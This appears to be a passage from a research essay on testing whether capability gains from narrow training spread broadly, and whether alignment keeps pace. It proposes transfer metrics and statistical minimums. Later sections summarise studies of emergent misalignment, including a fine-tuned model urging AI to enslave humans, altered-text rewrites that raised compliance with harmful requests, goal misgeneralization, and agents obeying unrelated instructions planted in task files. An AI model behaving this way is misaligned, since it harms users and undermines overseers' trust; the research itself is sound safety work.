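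### Checkable and open-ended rewards

The studies also differ in how they reward the model. A program can check a number or run code, but a proof or a predicted web page needs a more open-ended judgment, usually by another language model. Open-ended rewards might teach broader skills, since they depend on more than the final answer.

The results don't follow that pattern. Yao and colleagues based their reward mainly on whether the work passed a set of automatic tests, and found that gains spread widely. Kong and colleagues had a language model judge whole proofs, and found that gains spread little to other types of task. *Qwen-AgentWorld* combined a language model's ratings with fixed rules, and found that gains spread widely. The experiments also differ in their models, tasks and data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the reward.

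### Final scores and timing

Most of these results compare scores only at the end of training. This is true of the 18 released models, the terminal agents trained on two domains, the textbook experiment and the transfer results in *Reasoning Gym*. Cheng and colleagues tested their models every ten steps, but their grid shows only one chosen point from each run. Such results can show that gains spread across many skills, but not whether those skills improved at the same time.

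Hu and colleagues tested a model every 100 steps during mathematics training. After 100 steps, it had gained 1.7 points in mathematics and lost 0.3 points elsewhere. After 1,200 steps, it had gained 4.7 points in mathematics and lost 1.5 points elsewhere. The gains became narrower as training went on, with no sudden change in the untrained domains.

Yang and colleagues plotted scores at every training step. Mathematics scores rose quickly whichever domain the model was training on, while logic and puzzle scores mostly leveled off early unless the model was training on those domains. The early rise in mathematics scores fits the idea that training was drawing out an ability the model already had.

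The terminal experiment in *Qwen-AgentWorld* comes closest to the simultaneous gains of Claim 1a. The gains in all the untrained domains appeared within the first 10 steps of reinforcement learning and remained stable up to step 100. The model is unlikely to have built up much new knowledge in so few steps. It could more easily have learned what a good prediction looks like, or started using knowledge it already had. The team tested the model only every 10 steps, so the order of the gains within the first 10 is unknown.

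Gains in untrained domains can also be temporary. When Li and colleagues trained the instruct version on logic-grid puzzles, its Countdown score rose from 24.4% before falling to 2.5%. Comparing only the first and last scores would have missed the early improvement. Cheng and colleagues found that a model trained on especially hard mathematics lost much of its accuracy on short programming problems after about 100 steps.

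## Deciding how much transfer is enough

There seems to be no published standard for how widely a gain must spread before it counts as general. The closest attempts were prompted by the EU's AI Act, which imposes duties on providers of "general-purpose" AI models and so requires someone to decide which models are general. In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) proposed testing a model in four broad domains, such as quantitative and logical reasoning, and combining the results into one measure of generality. They set no numerical threshold and argued that any threshold should depend on the context and change over time.

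In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) asked how much a model must change to count as a new one. They distinguished changes across many tasks from improvement at a few specific tasks, which is close to the difference between a general and a narrow gain. But they considered the threshold a policy choice and left it open.

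*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a Transferability Index, the nearest equivalent in machine learning research. The index divides a model's average relative gain outside mathematics by its average relative gain in mathematics, and any value above zero counts as positive transfer. A model that improved by 50% in mathematics and 0.1% elsewhere would therefore show transfer. That test is far too weak for an analogue of the sharp left turn, so the minimums proposed below need their own justification.

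### Three measures

The *transfer ratio* compares gains in untrained domains with the gain in the trained domain, in the same units:

transfer ratio = average gain in the untrained domains / gain in the trained domain

Suppose mathematics training raises a model's mathematics score by 40 points and its scores in law, medicine and history by 15, 9 and 0. The average gain in the three untrained subjects is 8 points, so the transfer ratio is 8/40 = 0.2. Ideally, each gain is the difference in score between the trained copy and a control copy.

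The *breadth share* is the fraction of untrained domains that gain at least some minimum, m, which the experimenter fixes in advance:

breadth share = untrained domains with a gain of at least m / all untrained domains tested

If m is 5 points, law and medicine pass and history doesn't, so the breadth share is 2/3, or 0.67.

To measure *simultaneity*, the experimenter chooses a window, such as a tenth of the training steps, and slides it along the run to the place where the untrained domains together gain the most. For each domain that improved, they calculate what share of its total gain falls inside the window, and then take the average:

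simultaneity = average of (gain inside the window / total gain)

Suppose a run lasts 1,000 steps and the best window goes from step 400 to step 500. Law gains 30 points over the whole run, 24 of them inside the window, and medicine gains 20 points, 12 of them inside. The shares are 0.8 and 0.6, so simultaneity is 0.7. If both domains had risen at a constant rate, simultaneity would be 0.1. Ten equal jumps at widely separated times would also give 0.1. To limit the effect of lucky scores, the experimenter can place the window using half of the test questions and calculate the shares with the other half.

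### Ratios from real experiments

Published results rarely include a control copy, but they are enough to calculate rough transfer ratios. When the Qwen Team trained a model to predict terminal output, the three untrained domains in *Qwen-AgentWorld* gained 11.8, 11.5 and 5.0 points. The average is 9.4, and 9.4/14.2 = 0.66. The other models in this table come from the 18 released models that Hu and colleagues tested:

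| Model | Trained gain | Untrained gain | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld experiment | +14.2 | +9.4 | 0.66 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +5.1 | +1.7 | 0.33 |
| Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder-7B | +30.1 | −23.3 | −0.77 |
| Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder-14B | +25.0 | +24.3 | 0.97 |
| OREAL-7B | −0.4 | +8.4 | −20.6 |
| Thespis-8B | −26.0 | −4.7 | 0.18 |

After training on mathematics, DeepScaleR gained a third as much in other areas as it did in mathematics. Hu and colleagues also give its gains as 5.40 in mathematics and 1.67 elsewhere, which makes the ratio 0.31. The 7B version of Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder gained in programming but lost about three quarters as much elsewhere. The 14B version has the best ratio in the table, but both versions started from models whose answers the scoring program probably couldn't read, so neither ratio is reliable.

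Hu and colleagues calculate these untrained gains by pooling all the questions and weighting each benchmark by its number of questions times the number of runs, so a large benchmark counts for much more than a small one. Someone who wants to know how many domains improved should give every domain equal weight.

The ratio can also change during training. In Hu and colleagues' controlled mathematics run, it went from −0.18 after 100 steps to −0.32 after 1,200, because the mathematics gain and the losses elsewhere both grew.

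### Near and distant domains

The 0.66 from *Qwen-AgentWorld* is weaker evidence of a general gain than a smaller ratio across distant domains would be, because all four domains share one task and one rating method. The method rates five qualities, including format, from 1 to 5 and converts the average to a scale from 0 to 100. One extra grade for format alone therefore adds 5 points, which is exactly how much the model gained at predicting the responses of external tools. Format alone could not easily explain the gains of nearly 12 points in the other two domains, which would take more than two extra grades, but a better style might also have raised the ratings for realism and quality.

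Neighboring domains often share formats, vocabulary and scoring methods, and any of these can raise scores in several domains at once. Mathematics and contract law share much less. If contract law scores rise a quarter as much as mathematics scores, the result is harder to explain without a skill that both domains use.

In the textbook experiment by Kong and colleagues, the transfer ratio is 0.95 for textbooks in other areas of mathematics, but only 0.06 for the two benchmarks with other types of task. Someone who saw only the 0.95 might conclude that the model's skill was almost completely general. The experimenter should therefore judge an experiment in open domains by its ratio for far domains alone.

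### How many questions a test needs

Before choosing a minimum gain, the experimenter has to know how much scores vary by chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from all the questions that it could have included. The *standard error* is the typical size of the chance error in a score. For a test of n questions on which a model scores a fraction p, it is:

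standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 50% on 400 questions has a standard error of √(0.25/400) = 0.025, or 2.5 points. The difference between two such scores, if they are independent, has a standard error of √(2.5² + 2.5²) = 3.5 points. To be significant at the usual 95% level, the difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors, or about 7 points. With 50 questions, it would have to exceed about 20 points.

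An experimenter can detect smaller differences by giving both copies of the model the same questions and comparing their answers one by one. This keeps questions that are hard for both copies from adding noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as that of a single score. With 400 questions, the necessary difference therefore falls from 7 points to about 5.

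Averaging several answers to each question helps further, since models often answer the same question differently on different attempts. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, Wang calculates that a difference must reach 11 points to be distinguishable from noise with independent scores, 8 with paired scores, and 2 to 4 with paired scores averaged over many attempts.

These figures are minimums for the observed difference. A test with a 5-point minimum will miss a true 5-point gain about half the time, because chance lowers the observed gain as often as it raises it. For a test to catch a true gain 80% of the time, the gain must be about 2.8 standard errors. With 400 questions, that is 7 points for paired scores and 10 for independent ones.

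Real tests are often noisier than this calculation suggests. If a law test asks ten questions about each of 40 cases, a model that misunderstands one case may get all ten wrong. Miller found that accounting for such groups of questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. The true errors would then be 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones, and a 5-point minimum would need to rise to 8 to 12 points.

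The more domains an experiment tests, the more likely it is that at least one will appear to improve by chance. If the model has not improved in any domain, each domain still has about a 2% chance of showing a 5-point gain in a paired test with 400 questions. With twelve domains, at least one will show such a gain about a quarter of the time. *evalci* (2026) reports a similar problem in a public ranking of models, where a third of the gaps between neighboring models were no longer significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. An experimenter who wants to say that law in particular improved needs such a correction. The breadth share is less sensitive to chance gains. If errors in different domains are independent, the chance that six of twelve unchanged domains all appear to improve is less than one in a million.

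These calculations don't account for luck in training, so the experimenter should repeat the whole run with several random seeds and check that the gain lasts. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues tested saved copies of OLMo3 32B, an open language model, on sums whose worked examples happen to have the answers 1, 2 and 3. A model can do the next sum or continue the pattern with 4. The model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. An experimenter who tested only the last two of these copies would have recorded a huge jump in capability. Scores on ordinary benchmarks rose smoothly, so this problem mainly affects tests with a misleading pattern the model can follow. Even so, a gain should last for at least three successive saved copies before anyone calls it a jump.

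### Proposed minimums

These minimums assume tests of about 400 questions, paired scores, and a 5-point minimum gain for the breadth share. They apply in addition to the requirements about novelty and new options for action.

| Claim | Trained gain | Transfer ratio | Breadth share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence about one mechanism | None | None | None |
| Partial analogue in a closed task world | 20 points | 0.5 | 0.75 of all untrained task families |
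| Full analogue across open domains | 20 points | 0.25 | 0.5 of at least 12 far domains |

Simultaneity needs to reach 0.5 only if the experiment is meant to reproduce Claim 1a. When the window is a tenth of the run, 0.5 is five times the 0.1 that a steady rise would give. A minimum of 0.9 would exclude runs in which a few domains start slightly early or finish slightly late, while a minimum of 0.2 would admit runs that are hard to distinguish from an uneven but gradual rise.

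The standard for a closed task world is stricter because the experimenter wrote the rules, so they can test every task family and may have made the families more alike than they intended. If performance improved on only half of the families, the trained skill might apply only to families that resemble the training tasks. Requiring improvement on every family would be too strict, though, because one family might depend on a rule unrelated to the shared skill. Failure on that family would be weak evidence about whether the rest share a core.

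For open domains, a breadth share of 0.9 would probably be too strict, even though the sharp left turn is supposed to reach nearly everything. A bottleneck skill raises performance only where the model already has the other knowledge it needs. Also, if all twelve domains truly gained 5 points, noise would leave only about half of them passing. A minimum of 0.2 would be too loose, because three of twelve domains would be enough, and a few overlooked legal or medical problems in the training data might account for those gains. Requiring at least twelve domains makes it less likely that a few such overlaps decide the result.

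Requiring a transfer ratio near 1 would be too strict for distant domains. Mathematics training teaches facts and methods that are useful only in mathematics, so the trained domain should gain more even if a shared core has also improved. But with a minimum of zero, a 40-point gain in mathematics with a 1-point gain elsewhere would pass. With a minimum of 0.25, a 20-point gain in the trained domain must come with an average gain of at least 5 points in far domains, and 5 points is also the minimum for counting a single domain as improved.

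### Four invented runs

The following runs are invented to show how the minimums work. The untrained gain is an average over the domains in brackets.

| Run | Trained gain | Untrained gain | Transfer ratio | Breadth share | Simultaneity | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grokking on addition | +99 | 0 (12 other operations) | 0 | 0/12 = 0 | – | Evidence about one mechanism |
| Mathematics training with near transfer only | +40 | +1 (12 far domains) | 0.03 | 1/12 = 0.08 | – | Evidence about one mechanism |
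| Closed-world learner | +90 | +62 (37 task families) | 0.69 | 32/37 = 0.86 | 0.80 | Partial analogue, including Claim 1a |
| Broad but gradual gain | +40 | +14 (12 far domains) | 0.35 | 9/12 = 0.75 | 0.15 | Full analogue, without Claim 1a |

The grokking run has the most dramatic curve on its trained task but shows no transfer. It is still useful to someone who has worked out how the network adds and wants to see what happens when that circuit starts to determine its output.

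In the mathematics run, the experimenter also tested four near domains, such as geometry and statistics, which gained 24 points on average. Their ratio is 0.6, but the verdict depends only on the far domains. The run supports a claim about a mechanism only if the experimenter has also isolated that mechanism.

The closed-world learner trains on three families of puzzles throughout and eventually solves 32 of the 37 other families. It masters the three training families long before the others improve. If the experimenter measured gains only after that point, the gain on the training families would be close to zero, so the experimenter has to measure from the start of the run.

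The gradual run passes even though its curves show no sharp turn, because Claims 1a and 1b are optional. An experimenter can still study whether alignment keeps up with a broad gain that takes the whole run, but should say that the experiment doesn't reproduce a sudden transition. The novelty and consequence requirements still apply.

One real run comes close to passing. Huan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B-Base, a model that had only learned to predict text, on mathematics alone. It gained an average of 26.2 points on four mathematics benchmarks and 14.2 on eight others, which included programming, medical questions, planning and following instructions, giving a transfer ratio of 0.54. Its scores rose by at least 5 points on six of those eight.

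However, the evaluation covered only eight benchmarks, and some, such as programming, are fairly close to mathematics. The model had probably read about most of these subjects before the mathematics training. It also started at around 10% on a planning test and a conversational question-answering test, so it may have gained partly by learning to answer in a usable form. The run is good evidence that mathematics training can raise many scores, but it isn't yet evidence of new abilities in new domains.

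### Denominators that are too small or too large

The transfer ratio is unreliable when the trained gain is near zero. OREAL-7B lost 0.4 points in its own domain and gained 8.4 elsewhere, which gives a meaningless ratio of −20.6. If a model loses points both in its own domain and elsewhere, the ratio is positive and can look like successful transfer. Thespis got worse everywhere, yet its ratio is 0.18. Open-RS3, another model that Hu and colleagues tested, lost 0.59 points in its own domain and 0.34 elsewhere, so its ratio is 0.58, almost as high as in *Qwen-AgentWorld*.

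Franz (2007) explains in *Ratios* that if chance could account for the whole gain in the denominator, the true gain might be arbitrarily close to zero and the ratio arbitrarily large. No valid method can then put limits on the ratio. Fieller's method, which is standard, gives finite limits only when the denominator is clearly different from zero.

Suppose an experimenter tests one trained and twelve untrained domains with 400 questions each, and that the errors are independent. The standard error is 2.5 points for the trained gain and 0.7 for the average untrained gain. In each row of this table, the untrained gain is half the trained gain, so the measured ratio is always 0.5:

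| Trained gain | 95% interval for the transfer ratio |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.38 to 0.68 |
| 10 points | 0.30 to 1.02 |
| 5 points | 0.17 to 25 |
| 4 points | No finite limits |

This is the main reason for requiring a trained gain of 20 points. If the interval includes the minimum ratio, the run is undecided, and the experimenter can test more questions or repeat the training.

A very large trained gain causes the opposite problem, making the ratio low even when other domains improve a lot. In the four-domain grid from Yang and colleagues, the model trained on logic gained 76.6 points in logic and an average of 13.7 elsewhere, a ratio of 0.18. The model trained on mathematics gained 25.7 points in mathematics and an average of 7.3 elsewhere, a ratio of 0.28. Logic training improved the other domains by almost twice as much, but its ratio is lower because the model improved so much at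 logic itself. Experimenters should always report the average untrained gain next to the ratio.

### Averages, ceilings and answer formats

A high average can come from one domain. Huan and colleagues also trained a copy of Qwen3-14B-Base to imitate mathematics solutions that a stronger model wrote without extended thinking. This copy's Transferability Index was +741.5 on four benchmarks of other kinds of reasoning. The copy trained by reinforcement learning had an index of only +79.6, although it scored higher on eleven of the study's twelve benchmarks.

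One planning test accounts for this result. The imitating copy's score on it rose from 10.7% to 69.3%, a relative gain of 548%, while two of the other three scores in the group fell. The copy had also improved little in mathematics, so the index's denominator was small. Without the planning test, the copy's index would be about −25. Recalculating the index with each domain left out in turn would have revealed the problem.

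Burden and colleagues suggest combining a model's scores in different domains with a geometric or harmonic mean, which gives less weight to one very high score. These means don't work for gains, which can be zero or negative. Burden and colleagues also suggest counting the domains where the score passes a threshold, and the breadth share does the same for gains. By that measure, the imitating copy gained at least 5 points on only two of the eight benchmarks outside mathematics.

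*Ceilings* can hide a gain or exaggerate transfer. When Stojanovski and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic, its score on a new arithmetic task rose from 89.7% to 96.0%. The gain was only 6.3 points, but the model made about 60% fewer errors. If the trained domain is near its ceiling, the ratio of the gain in another domain to the gain in the trained one becomes too high. For example, a model trained on mathematics might go from 92% to 98% in mathematics and from 40% to 46% in law. The ratio is 1, but only because mathematics had little room to rise. In log-odds, the ratio is about 0.17.

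Learning the answer format can look like transfer. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model trained to find counterexamples to mathematical statements. After imitation training and then reinforcement learning, its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 13% to 65%. On GSM8K, a set of easier school problems that the original model already answered in the right format, its score rose only from 83% to 88%.

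After imitation alone, the model had already reached 55% on MATH-500, but its 82% on GSM8K was no better than before. Most of the 52-point gain on MATH-500 therefore came at a stage that brought no improvement on GSM8K, which had no format problems. MATH-500 is harder, so the model may have learned something that GSM8K was too easy to show, but a large part of the apparent transfer was probably formatting. The 5-point gain on GSM8K, which appeared only after reinforcement learning, is a better estimate of the improvement in reasoning, though it may be too low because GSM8K scores were already high.

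An experimenter can guard against this by including, for each domain, a test that the starting model already answers in the right format. A control copy trained only on the format would also help.

### Fixing the rule before the run

An experimenter can easily meet all of these minimums by choosing the domains after seeing the results. In the invented mathematics run, suppose one far domain gained 12 points and the other eleven averaged zero. If the experimenter reported only that domain and the four near ones, the breadth share would be 5/5 and the average untrained gain 21.6 points, a ratio of 0.54. The experiment would then seem to show wide transfer, even though the model was the same.

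This can happen without dishonesty. After seeing that the history score didn't improve, a researcher may notice that the test has badly worded questions and drop it. They might never have looked for them if the score had gone up. Lowering the minimum gain from 5 points to 3 or reporting the best saved copy of the model can have a similar effect.

Before training starts, the experimenter should therefore publish:

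- the trained domain, and every untrained domain with its distance
- the test for each domain, including the number of questions, the prompts and the scoring rule
- the minimum gain, the length of the window for simultaneity, and the minimums for the claim they hope to make
- which saved copies of the model they will compare, and how many times they will repeat the run
- what they will do about a test that turns out to be faulty

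Researchers can still explore the data afterward, as long as they label those results as exploratory. An unexpected gain in one domain may justify a new experiment with new questions.

Testing the rule on cases with known answers also helps. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a method that compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference, and includes changes it should detect. In a transfer experiment, the experimenter could compare two identical copies of the model and check that the breadth share is close to zero. They could then train another copy on all the domains and check that most domains pass. If most don't, the tests are probably too noisy or too close to their ceilings to detect transfer.

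The same method requires experimenters to set in advance how small a difference must be for two results to count as equivalent, and they need this limit to claim that a gain was narrow. If the law score rises by 2 points with a margin of error of 5, the true gain could be as large as 7, so the test hasn't shown that mathematics training leaves law unchanged. In the invented mathematics run, the twelve far domains gained 1 point on average, with a margin of about 1.4. The true average is unlikely to exceed 2.4 points, so the ratio is probably at most about 0.06, well below 0.25.

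People will still dispute the results of runs close to a minimum. A run passes with a breadth share of 6/12 and fails with 5/12, although a few questions in one domain could decide which it gets. Burden and colleagues note that such small differences also give people a chance to game a threshold. The experimenter should publish the gain and its margin of error for every domain, so that readers who prefer a stricter or looser minimum can apply it to the same results.

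## Testing alignment in the domains where capability has grown

A run that meets all of these minimums still reproduces only half of the sharp left turn. The other half is Claim 2, that alignment techniques stop working as capabilities spread. To test it, an experimenter has to check how the model behaves in the domains it has just become good at.

When a model has improved only at mathematics, worse behavior is weak evidence about whether alignment lags behind general ability. But suppose the mathematics training also makes the model good at drafting contracts, which it couldn't do before. Its alignment training can't have included practice at drafting contracts honestly. Claim 2 is about whether the model's honesty extends to contracts anyway, which no mathematics test can settle.

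Good behavior in one setting may not carry over to another. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites a finding that standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. The experimenter therefore needs a separate alignment test for each domain that counts towards the breadth share. Good results from before the jump are a weak baseline, because a model that couldn't yet draft contracts, for example, would have produced no dishonest ones whatever its alignment.

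### Four combinations of capability and behavior

In this table, a change in behavior means a move away from what the developers intended.

| | Behavior changes in few domains | Behavior changes in many domains |
|---|---|---|
| Capability rises in few domains | Evidence about a side effect of the training, with almost no bearing on Claim 2 | Evidence that narrow training can spread bad behavior, but not an analogue of the sharp left turn |
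| Capability rises in many domains | Evidence that alignment mostly kept up, unless the failures are concentrated in newly reached domains | The closest match to the prediction, if the training did not teach the misbehavior directly |

When a model's capability rises in most domains but its behavior changes in only a few, which domains it fails in matters more than how many. A model that misbehaves in three domains out of twelve has mostly stayed aligned, but the result still supports Claim 2 if those three are the only domains it couldn't handle at all before the jump in capability.

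Narrow training can change a model's behavior broadly without making it more capable. Researchers have produced this combination many times, and it is the one most likely to mislead people.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. They published the work in *Nature* in January 2026. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned one did so more than 80% of the time, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a Nature Asia press release on the paper. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. When asked for philosophical thoughts, the fine-tuned model suggested that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

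They also checked the model's capabilities, because fine-tuning can damage a model, and that damage alone may cause bad answers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that scores on certain standard benchmarks did not drop much, but they ask for a broader set of checks.

The effect also occurs outside code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on bad advice in any of these areas caused broad misalignment, while training on good advice in the same areas did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

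One narrow change had effects in many domains, but it did not make the model able to do anything new, so this was not a small sharp left turn. Similarly, a shop worker who falls out with their employer may be rude to customers in every department without having learned anything about what the departments sell.

Wang and colleagues provide experimental evidence for this interpretation. They found a pattern in GPT-4o's internal activity, which they call a "toxic persona", that became more active in the misaligned models. Strengthening this pattern in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers without any fine-tuning, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. The original model must therefore have been able to produce them. Further fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples also fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

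The most thorough follow-up is *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, in which Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 narrow datasets. They tested the models for eight kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and discrimination, using 3,202 test items. They excluded items from the same domain as the training, so a model trained on insecure code, for example, wasn't scored on requests for malware. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no misalignment.

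They measure each change as a share of the room left for behavior to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives users in 10% of cases before training and 37% after, the shift is 0.27/0.9 = 0.3. Capability is the average score on three benchmarks, covering science questions, school mathematics and following instructions. The table shows averages over the 13 datasets:

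| Model | Shift towards misbehavior | Change in capability (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

No model gained more than 1.3 points, which is far short of a general capability gain. Domingues and colleagues suspect that part of Ministral's shift reflects lost capability. Llama-3.3-70B is a clearer case because its behavior got much worse while its capability hardly changed. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, possibly because the fine-tuning method reached less of its unusual architecture. The researchers trained each combination only once, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

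The amount of misalignment is hard to measure precisely. Gupta and colleagues scored the same set of answers in several ways and found misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the AI judge and how they treated borderline scores. They also fine-tuned a model on unpopular but harmless aesthetic preferences, and 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. A small rise in misbehavior after a capability jump could therefore be an effect of unusual training data.

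Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, are more skeptical. They reproduced emergent misalignment with risky financial advice, then seemed to reverse it with 40 examples of safe advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. An experimenter testing whether alignment survives a second stage of training should also match surface features such as length.

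Emergent misalignment can also confound an experiment in which capability rises broadly. Suppose a grader accidentally rewards cheating during mathematics training, and the model becomes both more capable and less honest in twelve other domains. Learning to cheat might have caused the dishonesty by itself. To check, the experimenter could train another copy of the original model to cheat in the same way on problems too easy to improve its capabilities. If that copy becomes equally dishonest, the capability gain probably wasn't the cause. A draft post, *Does the Friendliness of Current LLMs Depend on Poor Generalization?*, suggests a complementary test: give the same alignment training to models that generalize to different degrees and compare the results.

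### The same questions in an altered form

Some experiments seem to show capability generalizing to new domains while alignment does not. In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (September 2026), Li, Sovrano and colleagues rewrote test questions by a fixed, reversible rule that changed the text's appearance but not its meaning. They taught models to work with the altered text, either by fine-tuning or with examples in the prompt. They then compared the models' scores on three ordinary benchmarks with the share of harmful requests the models obeyed.

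These are the results for GPT-4.1 mini, which they fine-tuned:

| Test | Ordinary text, before | Altered text, before | Ordinary text, after | Altered text, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 79.3% | 0% | 62.7% | 53.0% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 90.7% | 0% | 89.0% | 90.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.7% | 0% | 83.0% | 88.0% |
| Harmful requests obeyed | 0% | 0% | 13.3% | 74.3% |

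After fine-tuning, the model was about as good at science and mathematics in altered text as in ordinary text, but it complied with more than five times as many harmful requests in altered text. Gemini 3 Flash, which was given examples only in its prompt, complied with 2.3% of harmful requests in ordinary text and 43.0% in altered text, while its benchmark scores fell only slightly. For Claude 4 Sonnet, compliance rose from 0% to 12.0%.

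Harmful training examples, which made up a tenth of the examples used to fine-tune GPT-4.1 mini, do not seem to fully explain the result. Llama3-8B was trained with no harmful examples and still obeyed 40.3% of harmful requests in altered text, compared with 1.7% in ordinary text. Flattery and biased answers also became more common in altered text in the two models tested for them.

Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B were exceptions. Mistral-7B obeyed about 80% of harmful requests in either form. Qwen2.5-7B became less safe, but it also lost its competence in mathematics, where its score fell from 75.0% to 4.7%. Each test had only 100 questions, although Li and colleagues averaged most results over three runs.

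Altered text is not a new domain, however. A chemistry question requires the same chemistry in either form, and the only new skill is reading and writing the altered text. The models also received training or examples for that skill, so the experiment fails the novelty requirement. The models did not become more capable overall, either. In ordinary text, GPT-4.1 mini lost 16.6 points on general knowledge, and Llama3-8B's science score fell from 84.3% to 57.3%. The study is good evidence that the form of a request can affect alignment more than it affects competence, which is one way Claim 2 could come true, but it doesn't show what happens when a model learns to do new things.

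Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, come somewhat closer, because they tested their models on tasks the models weren't trained on. They trained a small language model to imitate a stronger one at managing customer records. In one version the stronger model followed safety rules, such as warning the user about an invalid email address, and in the other it had none. On the training tasks, the small model's imitation error was similar in both versions, 16.5 with the rules and 15.8 without. On new tasks it was 25.9 with the rules and 16.9 without.

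Slutzky and colleagues suggest that doing a task safely depends on the task's details in a more complicated way than just doing it does. They prove a version of this for a simple control problem, where under certain conditions a small change in the task can require a much larger change in the best safe controller than in the best ordinary one. If the same holds more widely, alignment could lag behind capability on new tasks even after perfect training on the original ones. They also tested a language model, but all its new tasks came from one customer-records benchmark, so those results aren't evidence about distant domains.

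### Failing at the task or pursuing the wrong goal

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 mini obeyed no harmful requests written in altered text. It also answered no questions correctly in such text, so its perfect safety score was not evidence of alignment. A low score on an alignment test can be just as ambiguous, because the model may have been aligned but not capable enough to pass.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) distinguishes two ways a system can go wrong outside its training conditions. It can act incompetently, which the paper calls *capability misgeneralization*, or competently pursue an unintended goal, which it calls *goal misgeneralization*. In the paper's example, an agent playing a game earns rewards for opening boxes and uses up one key per box. Boxes outnumber keys during training, so it makes sense to collect every key. When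 keys outnumber boxes, the agent skillfully keeps collecting keys it has no use for.

Greater competence can make a flawed goal more harmful. Ngo and colleagues describe a system that predicts the results of its possible actions and chooses the one it rates highest. Better predictions will usually reduce its blunders, but they also help it reach the wrong result if its ratings are biased. If harm rises after a capability jump, the goal may therefore have been wrong all along. To find out whether the jump changed the goal, the experimenter needs to test the model in situations it could handle before the jump.

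*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both a competence failure and goal misgeneralization in one agent. The agent had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a competence failure. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent navigated well but kept following the partner and incurring penalties. The researchers call a failure goal misgeneralization only if the model is capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. They provisionally define a model as having a capability if a better prompt or a little extra training quickly brings it out.

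*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) counted capability failures and goal failures separately in a platform game where the coin was always at the end of the level during training. An agent that died or got stuck had failed at the task, and one that skipped a moved coin and ran to the end had pursued the wrong goal. But the paper measured competence on levels like those in training. An experimental analogue of the sharp left turn needs to measure competence in the new domain, where it is most in doubt.

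Scores from existing safety benchmarks can't replace a competence test. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) examines a benchmark in which models judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, and it is right 52.7% of the time because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. The benchmark's main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of those two rates, which is 0.69 for this program. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

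High competence doesn't guarantee alignment either. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested agents on computer tasks whose files contained both useful hints and unrelated instructions, and counted an agent as aligned if it used the hints and ignored the unrelated instructions. GPT-5.5 solved 73% of tasks on a standard benchmark but scored only 23% for alignment, while Claude Opus 4.7 solved 70% and scored 72%. GPT-5.5 used the hints better than any other model, so its low score came from carrying out the unrelated instructions as well.

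An experimenter can therefore give the model the same tasks twice in each newly reached domain. The first time, the prompt states exactly how to behave, which tests competence. The second time, the prompt leaves this out and the task offers a tempting shortcut that the developers wouldn't want. Here are some invented results:

| New domain | Done properly with exact instructions | Done properly when a shortcut is available | Interpretation |
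|---|---|---|---|
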